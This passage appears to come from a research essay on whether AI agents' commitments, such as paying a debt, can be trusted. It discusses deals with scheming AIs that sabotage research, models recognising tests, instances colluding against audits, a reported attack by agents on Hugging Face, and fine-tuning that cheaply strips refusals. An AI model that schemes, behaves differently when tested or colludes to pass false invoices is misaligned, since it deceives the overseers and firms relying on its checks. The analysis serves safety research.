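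The purchase also shows a problem with letting the operator's policy decide who can cancel a promise. The operator is the buyer, so it could write a policy that lets its finance department cancel its debts, whereas the operator in the simulated workplace has no obvious interest in breaking promises to its own staff. A seller would want the rule in the weights to accept a release only from the seller or someone the seller has named. The seller could sign a release with its own key, so that the buyer's office could not cancel a debt just by claiming that the seller had agreed.

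### Deals meant to bind every instance

Only the instance that handles the invoice needs the receipt, but some promises are meant to cover everything a model does. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers an AI that secretly works against its developer but is too weak to have much chance of taking control. The developer would offer it something it wants, such as a donation to a foundation that represents its interests. In return, the AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging research or do honest safety work. A promise to stop sabotage does the developer little good if only the instance that made it keeps it.

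Redwood Research suggests three ways to make the deal hold in other contexts. One is for the AI to write a short summary at the end of the negotiation, which the developer would place at the start of later prompts. This leaves the weights unchanged, but each instance would have to trust that the developer had not edited the summary. The method also works better for a few large deals than for the thousands of open orders a purchasing agent might have.

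The AI might instead use a secret signal that other instances would recognise. With fixed weights, they could recognise it only if training had already prepared them to, or if they would all work out the same signal by reasoning. The signal also doesn't specify the terms of the promise, and anyone who sees it can copy it.

Redwood Research thinks the best option in practice is probably to train the model on documents about the negotiation and its outcome. Later instances would then know about the deal as they know other facts, without a reminder in their input. But they would run on different weights from the instance that agreed, so the weights would no longer be fixed, which is what made them look like a commitment device. The developer could also train in a false record, and the training may change other behaviour. A training run would also be out of proportion to a purchase worth 6.

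How consistent the AI has to be depends on what the developer is paying for. One instance can provide evidence of its own misalignment in a single conversation, and the developer can check it and pay immediately. The AI only has to respond to the offer, so even a model that pursues different aims under different prompts could take part. Months of honest research would require many instances to keep cooperating. A promise never to seize control would have to hold for almost every instance in every high-stakes situation, possibly for years. If each of 10,000 instances had a 99.9% chance of keeping that promise, and their failures were independent, the chance that all of them kept it would be about 1 in 22,000.

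Some models may be unable to make the broader kind of deal. Redwood Research mentions that an instance in another context might not convince itself that it had made one. A model might also scheme in some contexts and care only about its immediate reward in others, so the motives that led it to agree would not guide it when it had to keep the deal. The purchase is much easier because it requires one payment in one conversation, and the seller can see whether the money arrives.

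An AI's values might also drift during a long deployment, as it reflects on them or picks up ideas from other AIs. If the weights stay fixed, this can happen only through what instances read, such as saved notes and one another's messages. Both sides could limit the risk by making short deals and renewing them. Giving the AI time to think its position through before it agrees might also make it less likely to change its mind later.

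Forgetting also affects the negotiation, because the developer keeps whatever it learns while the AI by default forgets that the talks took place. An instance that admitted to being misaligned and then failed to reach a deal would have given away valuable information, and no later instance would know it had done so. Redwood Research therefore wants developers to promise compensation for such disclosures.

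### Why a later instance should believe the record

An instance that reads about a deal in its input has good reason to be suspicious, because developers routinely test models in invented situations and control nearly everything the models see. Finnveden's proposal for Redwood Research describes a developer that wants to tell an AI, truthfully, that a copy of it accepted payment on behalf of all its copies and that it should now do its part. He adds that an AI with one prompt might not be happy for a copy with a very different prompt to represent it.

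Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), a rough research note, develops the proposal into rules that an AI company could adopt. The company would choose two strings, called honesty tags, to mark the start and end of a statement, and promise never to lie intentionally between them. It would train its models to recognise the tags and distinguish them from similar strings. Only designated administrators could use the tags, and software would filter them out of everyone else's messages. The company would log each authorised use and publish a quarterly compliance report. It would also promise not to make deceptive offers of cooperation to models that did not know about the policy.

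As with the signed receipt, the weights contain the general rule, in this case that tagged statements are trustworthy, and the input contains the particular statement. A model can recognise a tag without an outside tool, which is an advantage over a signature. But anyone who learned the tag and got past the filter could attach it to any statement, whereas a signature is valid for only one text.

The draft allows some exceptions. The text used for a model's initial training may contain false statements between tags, since people will discuss the tags online. A company may also test a model with tagged lies if the model has to withstand any possible input, the company cannot filter out the tags, and it has trained the model not to trust them. This could apply to a purchasing agent that runs on a customer's own computers. Even where the tags worked, they would do little for ordinary invoices,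 because Forethought wants companies to use them rarely.

The policy would help only if models believed the company had adopted it. Forethought hopes that public discussion of the policy would end up in the training data and that advanced models could tell it from a fabrication. Forethought also leaves open whether the relevant individual is the weights, an instance with its prompt or a larger system of instances. This matters when one instance keeps a deal that another made, because the company has to decide whom to pay. Under the draft, the company would save the weights of its deployed models, and the prompts from experiments that deceived them, so that it could settle such questions later.

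An instance may believe the record and still not act on it. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements in their first experiment, so each model was in much the same position as an instance reading about a promise it does not remember. The models had no particular reason to doubt what they had announced, but they often did something else.

### Whether a model knows what it will do

To promise sincerely, the instance in conversation A needs reason to expect that the instance in conversation B will keep the promise. Both instances have the same weights, so the first might be able to predict what the second will do from what it knows about itself.

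Some experiments suggest that models have this kind of self-knowledge. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples that always chose the riskier of two options but never mentioned risk. When asked to describe its attitude to risk in one word, the model nearly always answered "bold", "aggressive" or "reckless". A version trained on the safer choices always answered "cautious". A model trained to honour receipts might similarly be able to report that it does, even if nobody had described the habit to it.

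This ability has limits that matter for promises. The risk-seeking model also tended to describe other people, such as a user's friend, as risk-seeking, though less strongly. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained models to pursue different goals depending on a feature of the user's message. These models gave a probability of 0.95 to the statement that their behaviour depended on the message in an unusual way, compared with 0.75 for models trained on the same data without the connection. But they could not name the feature. A model that stops paying whenever its prompt mentions a cash shortage might similarly report that it makes some exception, but be unable to tell the seller what the exception is. The same weakness would make it hard for a model to use a secret signal to itself.

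*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small adjustment to a model's weights was enough to produce this kind of self-description, but that the internal representations behind it were specific to each domain. A model that can describe its attitude to lotteries may therefore be poor at describing its attitude to debts.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews related work, including an experiment in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. It concludes that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling other models. However, these experiments mostly tested predictions of a model's answer to a single prompt, whereas a commitment in the weights is a matter of how often the model pays across many different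 inputs.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested predictions of such rates using nine behavioural evaluations and twelve model configurations from six developers. In one evaluation, a model had to predict, for each of many academic subjects, how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The table shows how closely predictions matched measured behaviour, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

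| Information given to the model | Asked about itself | Asked about capable AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Asking a model about itself therefore produced no better predictions than asking it about AI agents in general. When the models had the exact questions, the average of other models' self-predictions matched a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own prediction did. The average measured behaviour of the other models matched it even better (0.53). Frontier models showed no clear advantage over smaller models, although the data could not rule out a slight advantage.

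Given only a description, the models also estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. If this bias in their own favour extends to defaulting on debts, an instance that writes "I always pay" will usually be too optimistic, even when it is not trying to deceive anyone.

These results do not necessarily contradict those of Betley and colleagues, whose models had just acquired one strong and unusual habit. To explain the difference, Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the computation producing an answer represents that answer, but no single computation represents how often the model behaves a certain way across many contexts. That rate exists only as the policy in the weights. If they are right, the instance in conversation A can follow a reliable policy of paying debts and be unable to look up how reliable that policy is.

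None of the nine evaluations measured promise-keeping, so a model might predict its own record with debts better than these figures suggest. Developers could also try to train models to make such predictions. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models got better at predicting the behaviour covered by the training. But the training also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before it.

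A simpler solution is to measure how often the model honours valid receipts and include the result in conversation A's input. The agent could then tell the seller that the model honoured 97 out of 100 valid receipts in tests, which would support its promise without relying on introspection. But a seller who can get those test results directly does not need to ask the agent.

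## How the other party can judge the disposition

The seller should deliver if the chance of payment is above one half. The agent's own assurances do little to settle this, so the seller needs other evidence about how the model behaves. It can read whatever determines the agent's behaviour, try the model out, or find out how the model has treated other sellers. Suppose for now that the weights stay as they are and that the seller knows which model it is dealing with. (Proving which weights are running is a separate problem.)

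### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a computer program instead of a move, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) reproduces his solution to the prisoner's dilemma, a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

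Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives 0, exploiting a cooperator gives 3 and being exploited gives −1. Tennenholtz's program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so two players who both submit it get 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, that player gets 0 at best. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Gauthier had to assume that agents can partly detect one another's dispositions, but here each program receives the other's complete text.

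Tennenholtz's program is very fragile, because a renamed variable or an extra blank line makes it defect against a program that behaves identically. Later programs look for proofs about behaviour instead of matching text. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses one called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. No program can exploit DupocBot as long as its logical system proves only true statements.

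Two copies of DupocBot will cooperate with each other if the limit on proof length is large enough. This is less obvious, because each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. The argument uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. By this theorem, if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. If there were a short enough proof of the statement "both copies cooperate", both copies would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both copies cooperate. Both copies then find the proof and cooperate.

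What a program does when it finds no proof also matters. Duclaux and colleagues settle an open question about CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout CupodBot produces DupocBot, and the logical system treats the two actions alike, so the programs must make opposite moves when they meet. Since no program can exploit DupocBot, DupocBot must defect, while CupodBot cooperates and is exploited. A seller would likewise be safer if it delivered only on proof of payment than if it delivered unless it found proof of default.

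The purchase is simpler than the prisoner's dilemma because the buyer acts after the seller and doesn't need to predict anything. If the buyer's program were a few lines of ordinary code that pay 6 when the goods arrive, the seller could read them and put the chance of payment close to 1. But a seller who insists on proof will turn away some buyers who would have paid, because some programs cooperate only because a search of their own fails, and proving that a search fails can take longer than the search itself.

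### Language models as readers of programs

Until recently, programs that analyse each other existed mainly in theory. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read and write them. They first gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers removed the comments and replaced the class names, which often reveal the strategy. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time on these programs, and 84.2% of the time when every name was replaced with a meaningless string. Models made more mistakes on programs that choose at random.

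If a seller could judge buyers' payment programs this well, with 88% accuracy for both honest and dishonest buyers, a buyer judged honest would be more likely than not to pay as long as more than 12% of buyers were honest. But the test may have been easier than a real purchase. A program that always defects in round eleven would still count as cooperative, and the programs came from a research library, whereas a dishonest buyer would write one to mislead the seller.

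In a second experiment, agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other, then read their opponent's last program and wrote a new one, ten times. Some were told to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Another model judged that only the agents told to deceive regularly wrote feints, programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead. These agents did not do much better than their opponents.

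Readable programs evidently do not guarantee cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which the more successful types became more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a game of collecting coins on a grid, where taking the other player's coins costs that player points, the plain payoff maximizers took over.

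The agents' programs also analysed the opponent's code much more in the first round than in later ones, when they could respond to how the opponent had played. The seller in a single purchase has no earlier rounds to respond to.

### Why publishing weights is not enough

Many developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with the right hardware can then run the model or check whether two copies are identical, but they cannot tell from reading the weights what the model will do with an invoice. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, call this a "representational bottleneck". Feeding one network's weights into another takes too much computation, and the individual numbers have no clear meaning for the network that receives them. Two models with different weights can also have the same payment policy, so comparing weights would fail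 for the same reason as comparing program text.

Lin and colleagues have a language model write its strategy as source code, which other models can read. The buyer could similarly install a short program that pays whenever a valid receipt and a delivery record match. That may be the strongest evidence a seller can get from reading. But the program would then be the commitment device, and the model's disposition would matter only if the model could override the program.

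Without such a program, the seller would also have to read everything outside the weights that affects payment, including the system prompt and the software that moves the money. The prompt is in ordinary language, so the seller could check it for instructions to delay or avoid payment, but the buyer could show the seller one prompt and run another. DiGiovanni and Clifton identify this as a practical obstacle to their own proposal, which requires a party to demonstrate that the code it shared governs its behaviour.

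Partial knowledge of the opponent may be enough. Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight simple programs in the prisoner's dilemma and varied how much each one learned about its opponent, measured from 0 to 1 as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removed. They also varied the programs' caution. At a caution of 0.8, a program cooperates only if it assigns at least an 80% probability to facing an opponent it would choose to cooperate with.

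| Caution | Share of uncertainty removed before full cooperation appears |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1 |

(These figures are for information about how programs behave. At a caution of 0.5, information about the similarity of their code was enough when it removed 0.07 of the uncertainty.) At a caution of 0.8, every simulated population ended in mutual defection when the information removed 0.47 of the uncertainty, but every one reached full cooperation at 0.48. The numbers apply only to these eight programs and depend partly on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. But the pattern fits the purchase, where a seller with a comfortable margin can trade on a rough idea of the buyer's program, while one with a thin margin has to know much more.

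### Showing the commitment without showing everything

Letting the seller read the buyer's prompt can also cost the firm money. A seller who reads it to check the payment rule may learn that the goods are worth 10 to the firm, and could then ask for 9.90 instead of 6.

DiGiovanni and Clifton study this kind of problem with an example about war. One country offers to divide a disputed territory without knowing whether its rival's army is strong. If it thinks the army is probably weak, it makes a low offer, and a strong rival rejects it and fights. The rival could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack. So the rival keeps the inspectors out, and the two countries fight a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

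DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side submit a program that reveals private information only to programs committed to the agreed plan. If one side submits anything else, the others withhold their information from it and punish it. They prove that this can sustain any achievable outcome that leaves each party no worse off, on average, than the others could force it to be. In the purchase, the buyer's program would show its full instructions only to a seller's program bound to keep the price at 6.

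Another version doesn't require identical programs. It builds on a simpler program by Caspar Oesterheld, which cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. Without that small probability, two such programs would simulate each other forever. In the version with private information, a cheat can exploit the unconditional cooperation, but can gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game, which is about 2% of that payoff when ε is 1%.

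DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no current AI system or human institution is transparent enough for this. They suggest that copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a secure box, which would report only the results and delete its contents if a copy tried to leak a secret. They warn that independently trained neural networks may be unable to interpret each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. For an ordinary purchase, it might be simpler for an auditor both sides trust to read the buyer's prompt and report only whether it interferes with payment.

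### Trying the model many times

A seller who cannot read a model's weights can still test it by repeatedly presenting it with a completed deal and checking whether it pays. A human clerk would remember the earlier trials and might soon guess their purpose. A model without memory starts every trial from the same weights and sees only its current input, so earlier trials cannot influence later ones, which makes it unusually easy to test.

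Suppose the model pays in all 300 trials. If its true failure rate were 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and a higher failure rate would make it even less likely. The seller can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%, meaning that the method gives too low a bound at most 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% chance that the rate is that low, which would also depend on what the seller believed beforehand.

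The same calculation shows how many clean trials other sellers would need.

| Failure rate to rule out | Who might need this | Clean trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | The seller in the purchase | 5 |
| 16.7% or more | A seller whose goods cost 5 | 17 |
| 1% or more | A creditor owed many payments | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | A creditor who cannot afford one default | 2,995 |

Five trials without a failure are enough for the purchase because the seller only needs the chance of payment to be above one half. Three hundred would put the lower bound on that chance at about 99%. With one failure in 300 trials, the lower bound would still be about 98.4%.

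The seller should run the trials itself, or at least fix their number in advance and see every result. A model that pays only 40% of the time will pay five times in a row in about one of every hundred five-trial tests. A dishonest buyer could easily repeat the test until that happened and show the seller only that result.

The trials also have to resemble the real occasion, with the same prompt, tools, settings and kind of invoice, because the 300-trial bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Suppose the model refuses to pay whenever an invoice contains a phrase found in one ordinary invoice in 10,000. There is a 97% chance that none of 300 ordinary invoices would contain the phrase, so the model would probably pass. As with the cash-shortage exception described earlier, the seller would be unprotected against a buyer who knew about the phrase.

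### When the model can recognise a test

Even a test that accurately copies the real set-up may mislead the seller if the model can distinguish the two. Developers and outside testers have reported that recent models' written reasoning sometimes mentions that a situation looks like a test, and in some experiments models have distinguished evaluations from ordinary use better than chance. It is unclear how often this would happen with a routine invoice, and it does no harm if the model pays either way. But a model may detect a test without mentioning it, so the seller cannot rule out the problem just by reading the model's reasoning.

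Duclaux and colleagues prove that what players learn about each other does not help them if each can replace its program with another that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move in the actual game. The stable outcomes are then the same as in the ordinary game, which for the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. One of their examples is testing from the outside, where a program can behave perfectly on every test input and do anything on the others. Tests therefore deter cheating only if the program cannot tell the real input from a test.

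*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) shows what a tester can achieve when an AI cannot tell tests from real use. The tester is deciding whether to deploy an AI that may be misaligned, meaning that it wants to do something she does not want. She cannot punish it or limit its options, but she can test it as often as she likes and erase its memory after each test. The AI knows her plan, but because it cannot tell tests and real use apart, it has to behave well with the same probability every time.

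In the purchase, suppose the seller runs *N* tests and delivers only if the model pays in all of them, and suppose the model cares only about the buyer's money. If it pays with probability γ each time, it passes every test with probability γᴺ. It then gains 4 if it pays for the real delivery and 10 if it does not, so the buyer's expected gain is

γᴺ × [4γ + 10(1 − γ)] = γᴺ(10 − 6γ).

With no tests, the buyer's expected payoff is highest when the model never pays. With one test, it is highest when the model pays with probability γ = 5/6, and with two tests it is highest when the model always pays. For always paying to be best, the number of tests must be at least the price divided by what the buyer keeps after paying. That ratio is 6/4 here, so two tests are enough, but at a price of 9 the seller would need nine. This agrees with the earlier calculation about fake records, in which paying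 was better if the chance of being in a test was above 0.6. With two tests and one real delivery, that chance is 2/3.

Chen and colleagues focus on a harder case, in which the AI would rather not be deployed than behave well. A buyer faces this case if its plans have changed and the goods are now worth only 5 to it, because paying would leave it with −1. Its model won't always pay, since the buyer would then do better with no deal. According to their formula, its best choice is to pay with probability *N*/(*N* + 1) × 5/6.

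| Number of tests | Chance that it pays each time | Chance that it passes every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 42% |
| 2 | 56% | 31% |
| 10 | 76% | 6% |
| 20 | 79% | 1% |

With more tests, this buyer is more likely to fail at least one, and also more likely to pay on the rare occasions when it passes them all and receives the goods.

The seller may be tempted to abandon its rule. After ten tests, it knows that even this buyer pays 76% of the time, so delivering would be profitable even if the buyer had failed a test. But if the buyer expects the seller to deliver anyway, it has no reason to pay. Chen and colleagues show that a tester who cannot commit to her rule can do as well as if she could identify and refuse the misaligned AIs, but no better.

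The AI's lack of memory is essential to this result. An AI with memory could count the tests, and if it reached the last possible occasion, it would know that the occasion was real. Chen and colleagues show that when the AI has memory and the number of tests is limited, a tester who cannot commit to her plan gains nothing from testing.

Their conclusions partly hold if the AI picks up clues about whether it is in a test or in real use. If every clue also appears in tests with some minimum frequency, enough tests will still expose almost every misaligned AI. A clue that appears only in real use is more damaging. If the model in the original purchase recognises one real delivery in five with certainty, it will withhold payment in those cases. Enough tests can make it pay in the rest, so the seller would be paid 80% of the time, which still makes delivery worthwhile. If the model recognised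 more than half of real deliveries, no amount of testing would make delivery worthwhile.

Chen and colleagues assume that the tester controls the AI's memory and can simulate the task convincingly. A seller does not run the buyer's software, so it would need its own access to the same model and an accurate copy of the buyer's prompt. Chen and colleagues also assume that the AI chooses the best strategy for its goals, which a trained model may not do. Their AI behaves well only because it might be in a test, so the seller would lose its protection if the model became sure that a delivery was real, whereas a model disposed to pay its debts would still pay.

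### A reputation that all instances share

A seller can also ask how the model has treated others. Every instance of a model has the same weights, so if one instance fails to pay, that is evidence about all of them. Among human buyers, one person's failure to pay is only weak evidence about the next person.

For example, suppose a seller thinks there is a 90% chance that a model is the reliable kind, which pays 99% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is a kind that pays only 20% of the time. The seller puts the chance of payment at about 91%. If the seller then hears that an instance has defaulted on another seller, and knows nothing else about the model's record, it should lower its estimate for every instance to about 28% and stop delivering. If the buyers had been unrelated people, the estimate for everyone but the defaulter would still be 91%.

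A report that the model has paid also informs other sellers. A seller who was only 30% sure that the model was reliable would put the chance of payment at 44% and refuse to deliver. After hearing that the model paid someone else once, the seller should raise that estimate to 74%. Sellers can therefore rely on a model they have never dealt with, which they could not do with a new human customer.

A widely used model will have some defaults on its record even if it is very reliable. A model that pays 99% of the time is almost certain to default at least once in 1,000 purchases, so sellers who stopped trading after any default would soon have almost no one to trade with. Sellers need to know the default rate, so the record has to include payments as well as complaints. One default in 100 recorded purchases would hardly worry the seller in the example.

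Sellers also need to know what caused a default. If the firm had told its agent to conserve cash, the default is better evidence about the firm than about the model. A useful record would include the firm, the model version and, if possible, the agent's instructions.

An agent that reliably pays one kind of debt may not pay another. In the catering contracts described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol typically breached by withholding the final payment, so a record that covered only the earlier payments would have made it look very reliable. Sellers who want to know whether an agent will make large or final payments need a record of how it handled such payments before.

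A bad reputation can also fail to deter whoever decides whether to pay. The instance in conversation B will have ended before the reputation has any effect, and the firm bears only part of the loss. Suppose a publicized default costs the model's users 100 in refused deliveries, shared in proportion to their purchases. A firm that makes 1% of those purchases loses 1 and gains 6 by not paying. The developer has more to lose, because customers may switch to another model. Shared reputation therefore gives the developer a reason to train a model that pays and to stop firms from overriding that disposition, but it may give an individual firm very little reason to pay a particular debt.

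### Threats and collusion

A seller that can verify that a buyer will pay can also verify that the buyer will refuse a fair price. Suppose the buyer's program visibly rejects any price above 3.10. A seller that considers only its own gain will accept 3.10, because it gains 0.10 by accepting and nothing by refusing. The program serves the same purpose as the bet made by Schelling's house buyer. If the seller's program also visibly rejects any price below 9.90, there is no deal, and the two forgo a combined gain of 7.

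DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem does not rule out such lopsided outcomes. In the purchase example, it would allow any price from 3 to 10, because at each of these prices both sides would do at least as well as with no deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that agents will need some way to agree on an outcome to aim for. Their programs also rely on threats to punish anyone who departs from the plan, and an extortionist could make a demand credible in the same way. One defence is for an agent to be just as visibly disposed to reject unfair terms, as Gauthier's constrained maximizer is.

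Cooperation between agents can also harm people who are not party to it. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI systems that check one another's work. Each system might gain by reporting the other's misconduct, but both do better if neither reports than if both do. The cooperative outcome of this prisoner's dilemma is therefore collusion against the people relying on the checks. For example, a firm might use one instance of a model to approve payments and another to audit them. If the two were disposed to cooperate with each other and could tell that they were dealing with a copy, the auditor might let false invoices through.

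As an example of unexpected collaboration, Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of those agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others. Duclaux and colleagues expect greater transparency to increase collusion among leading language models, as it did among their eight programs, but have not tested this.

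If they are right, it matters who has which information. A developer could publish how reliably its model pays debts, which sellers need to know, and firms could keep their auditing instances from learning which model they were checking. This would be harder in a purchase where the buyer's and seller's agents run on the same model, because the evidence that lets the seller's agent trust the buyer could also help the two agents collude against their firms.

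## How fine-tuning and replacement undo a commitment

Suppose the seller tests the buyer's model on Monday and is satisfied. The seller ships the goods on Wednesday, and the invoice falls due a week later. Monday's tests are evidence about instance B only if it runs on the same weights with the same instructions, and neither the seller nor the instance controls that.

### What further training changes

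During fine-tuning, a program gives the model an input together with a target answer, measures how improbable that answer is under the current weights, and adjusts the weights slightly to make it more probable. Engineers call each adjustment a gradient step. If θ stands for the current weights, the aim is to find a change Δθ that makes

log π(answer₁ | input₁; θ + Δθ) + log π(answer₂ | input₂; θ + Δθ) + …

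as large as possible. This is the objective for ordinary fine-tuning that Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, set out. It contains only the new examples, so it imposes no penalty when the model loses a habit that those examples do not exercise.

A model's chance of paying a debt depends on a great many weights that also produce its grammar and arithmetic, so a developer cannot freeze the disposition to pay separately. Even if some of the weights are frozen, changes to the rest can still change whether the model pays.

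A strong disposition does not get gentler treatment than a weak one either. Take a model that chooses only between "pay" and "withhold". One step of training on "withhold" lowers the score of "pay", relative to the alternative, by an amount proportional to the model's current chance of paying. A model that pays 95% of the time therefore gets a push almost twice as hard as one that pays half the time. It has further to go before it stops paying, but the early steps are the largest. (This follows from the formula and is not a measurement.)

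### How little training it took

The developer can retrain its model whenever it likes. A customer can sometimes have the model retrained through a tuning service, by uploading examples that the developer uses to train a private version without handing over the weights. Anyone who has downloaded a model with open weights can change it on their own machines without asking. The firm that owes the 6 may therefore be the one that alters the model.

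Experiments from 2023 and 2024 showed that fine-tuning can quickly undo earlier training. Qi, Zeng and their colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had trained to refuse harmful requests. Training on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, made the model comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Ten examples with no openly toxic content, which a filter for toxic text might have missed, had much the same effect.

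Fine-tuning on harmless data, in this case widely used collections of ordinary questions and answers, also made both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 less safe, though to a lesser extent. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten part of their safety training, or that training them to be helpful conflicted with it. A firm could similarly make its purchasing agent less honest by accident, for instance while fine-tuning it to recognize product codes.

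A later paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), offers a partial explanation. The researchers compared models before and after safety training and found that they differed mainly in the first few tokens of an answer. Without safety training, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of a set of harmful requests. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. Much of the safety-trained model's safety therefore seemed to come from opening with a refusal, and fine-tuning changed those opening tokens the most. Fine-tuning it on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

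A model's disposition to pay could be shallow in the same way. The model might have learned to begin replies to creditors with "We honour our debts" without learning much about what should follow. Training the disposition into all of the model's reasoning might make it more robust, but this is a guess.

Training on one narrow subject can also change behaviour on others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and his co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes and not mention them. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. When the training requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security, the broader change did not appear. So a seller could not assume that a model still treats debts the same way just because its new training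 data never mentioned them.

These experiments measured refusals and misaligned answers, not payment, and the models they tested are now old. Refusing a dangerous request and paying an invoice are both trained dispositions, so paying may be as easy to undo as refusing, but that is an inference. Fine-tuning on ordinary business records might even strengthen a habit of paying, since most of the bills in them end up paid.

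### Making a disposition harder to remove

One defence is to change the fine-tuning itself. The 2024 paper proposes an objective that limits how far training can shift the probabilities of the first few tokens, and safety training held up better under harmful fine-tuning with this limit. A developer that runs a tuning service could impose such a limit on its customers. It could also rerun standard payment tests after every tuning job and decline to serve any model that fails. Neither measure constrains someone who holds the weights, because that person chooses the objective and the tests.

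Another approach is to make the original training affect more of the answer than its opening words. *Direct preference optimization* is a common method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares it with a version that trains in stages. Across three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total, and the effect continued well past the opening words. The models trained this way were also more resistant when an attacker supplied the start of a harmful answer. That attack doesn't change the weights, so resistance to it doesn't show that the disposition would survive further training.

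Such methods would help the seller by making tampering more expensive. An altered model that pays 20% of its debts instead of 95% saves its owner an average of 0.75 × 6, or 4.5, on each debt of 6. If these amounts were in dollars, the $0.20 it cost to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals would be a small fraction of that saving. A defence that raised the cost of tampering to $1,000 would deter a firm with one such debt, but not a firm that expected to owe 300 of them and could save $1,350.

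### The same name on a different model

Even without fine-tuning, a seller can lose the model it tested when the developer retires it. Developers regularly retire models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available grow roughly in proportion to the number they serve, according to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Model deprecations*, lists as a downside that users who valued a retired model have to move to a newer one. A firm that placed orders through a model before its retirement would then settle the invoices through its successor.

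Anthropic has also pledged to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly, at least for as long as the company exists. For a commitment to work, though, the weights must still be in use when the debt falls due, not just stored. The archive could still help in a dispute, since the developer could run the old model on the old receipt and see whether it would have paid. Anthropic says it is exploring whether to keep some models public after retirement, but it has not promised to do so.

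A service may also switch models while keeping the name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. The company recorded the switch in a public changelog, but a seller dealing with a buyer's agent would have little reason to read it.

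Users may also be switched to a different model without notice. Resellers offer access to models such as GPT-5 where the developer does not sell it, or at a lower price. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked 24 such offers from three resellers by comparing the replies with the known response patterns of various models. Eleven of the 24 failed the identity check, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service but only about 37% through the resellers. The identifications are probable rather than certain, and the resellers were popular ones, not a random sample. Still, an honest firm could buy access to a model that pays its debts and unknowingly run one that does not.

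The instructions can change as well. Three times in 2025, users of X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) cites statements that blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Changing the prompt leaves the weights as they were, but it can still determine whether an agent keeps a bargain, as the experiments on contracts showed.

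### How much risk the seller can accept

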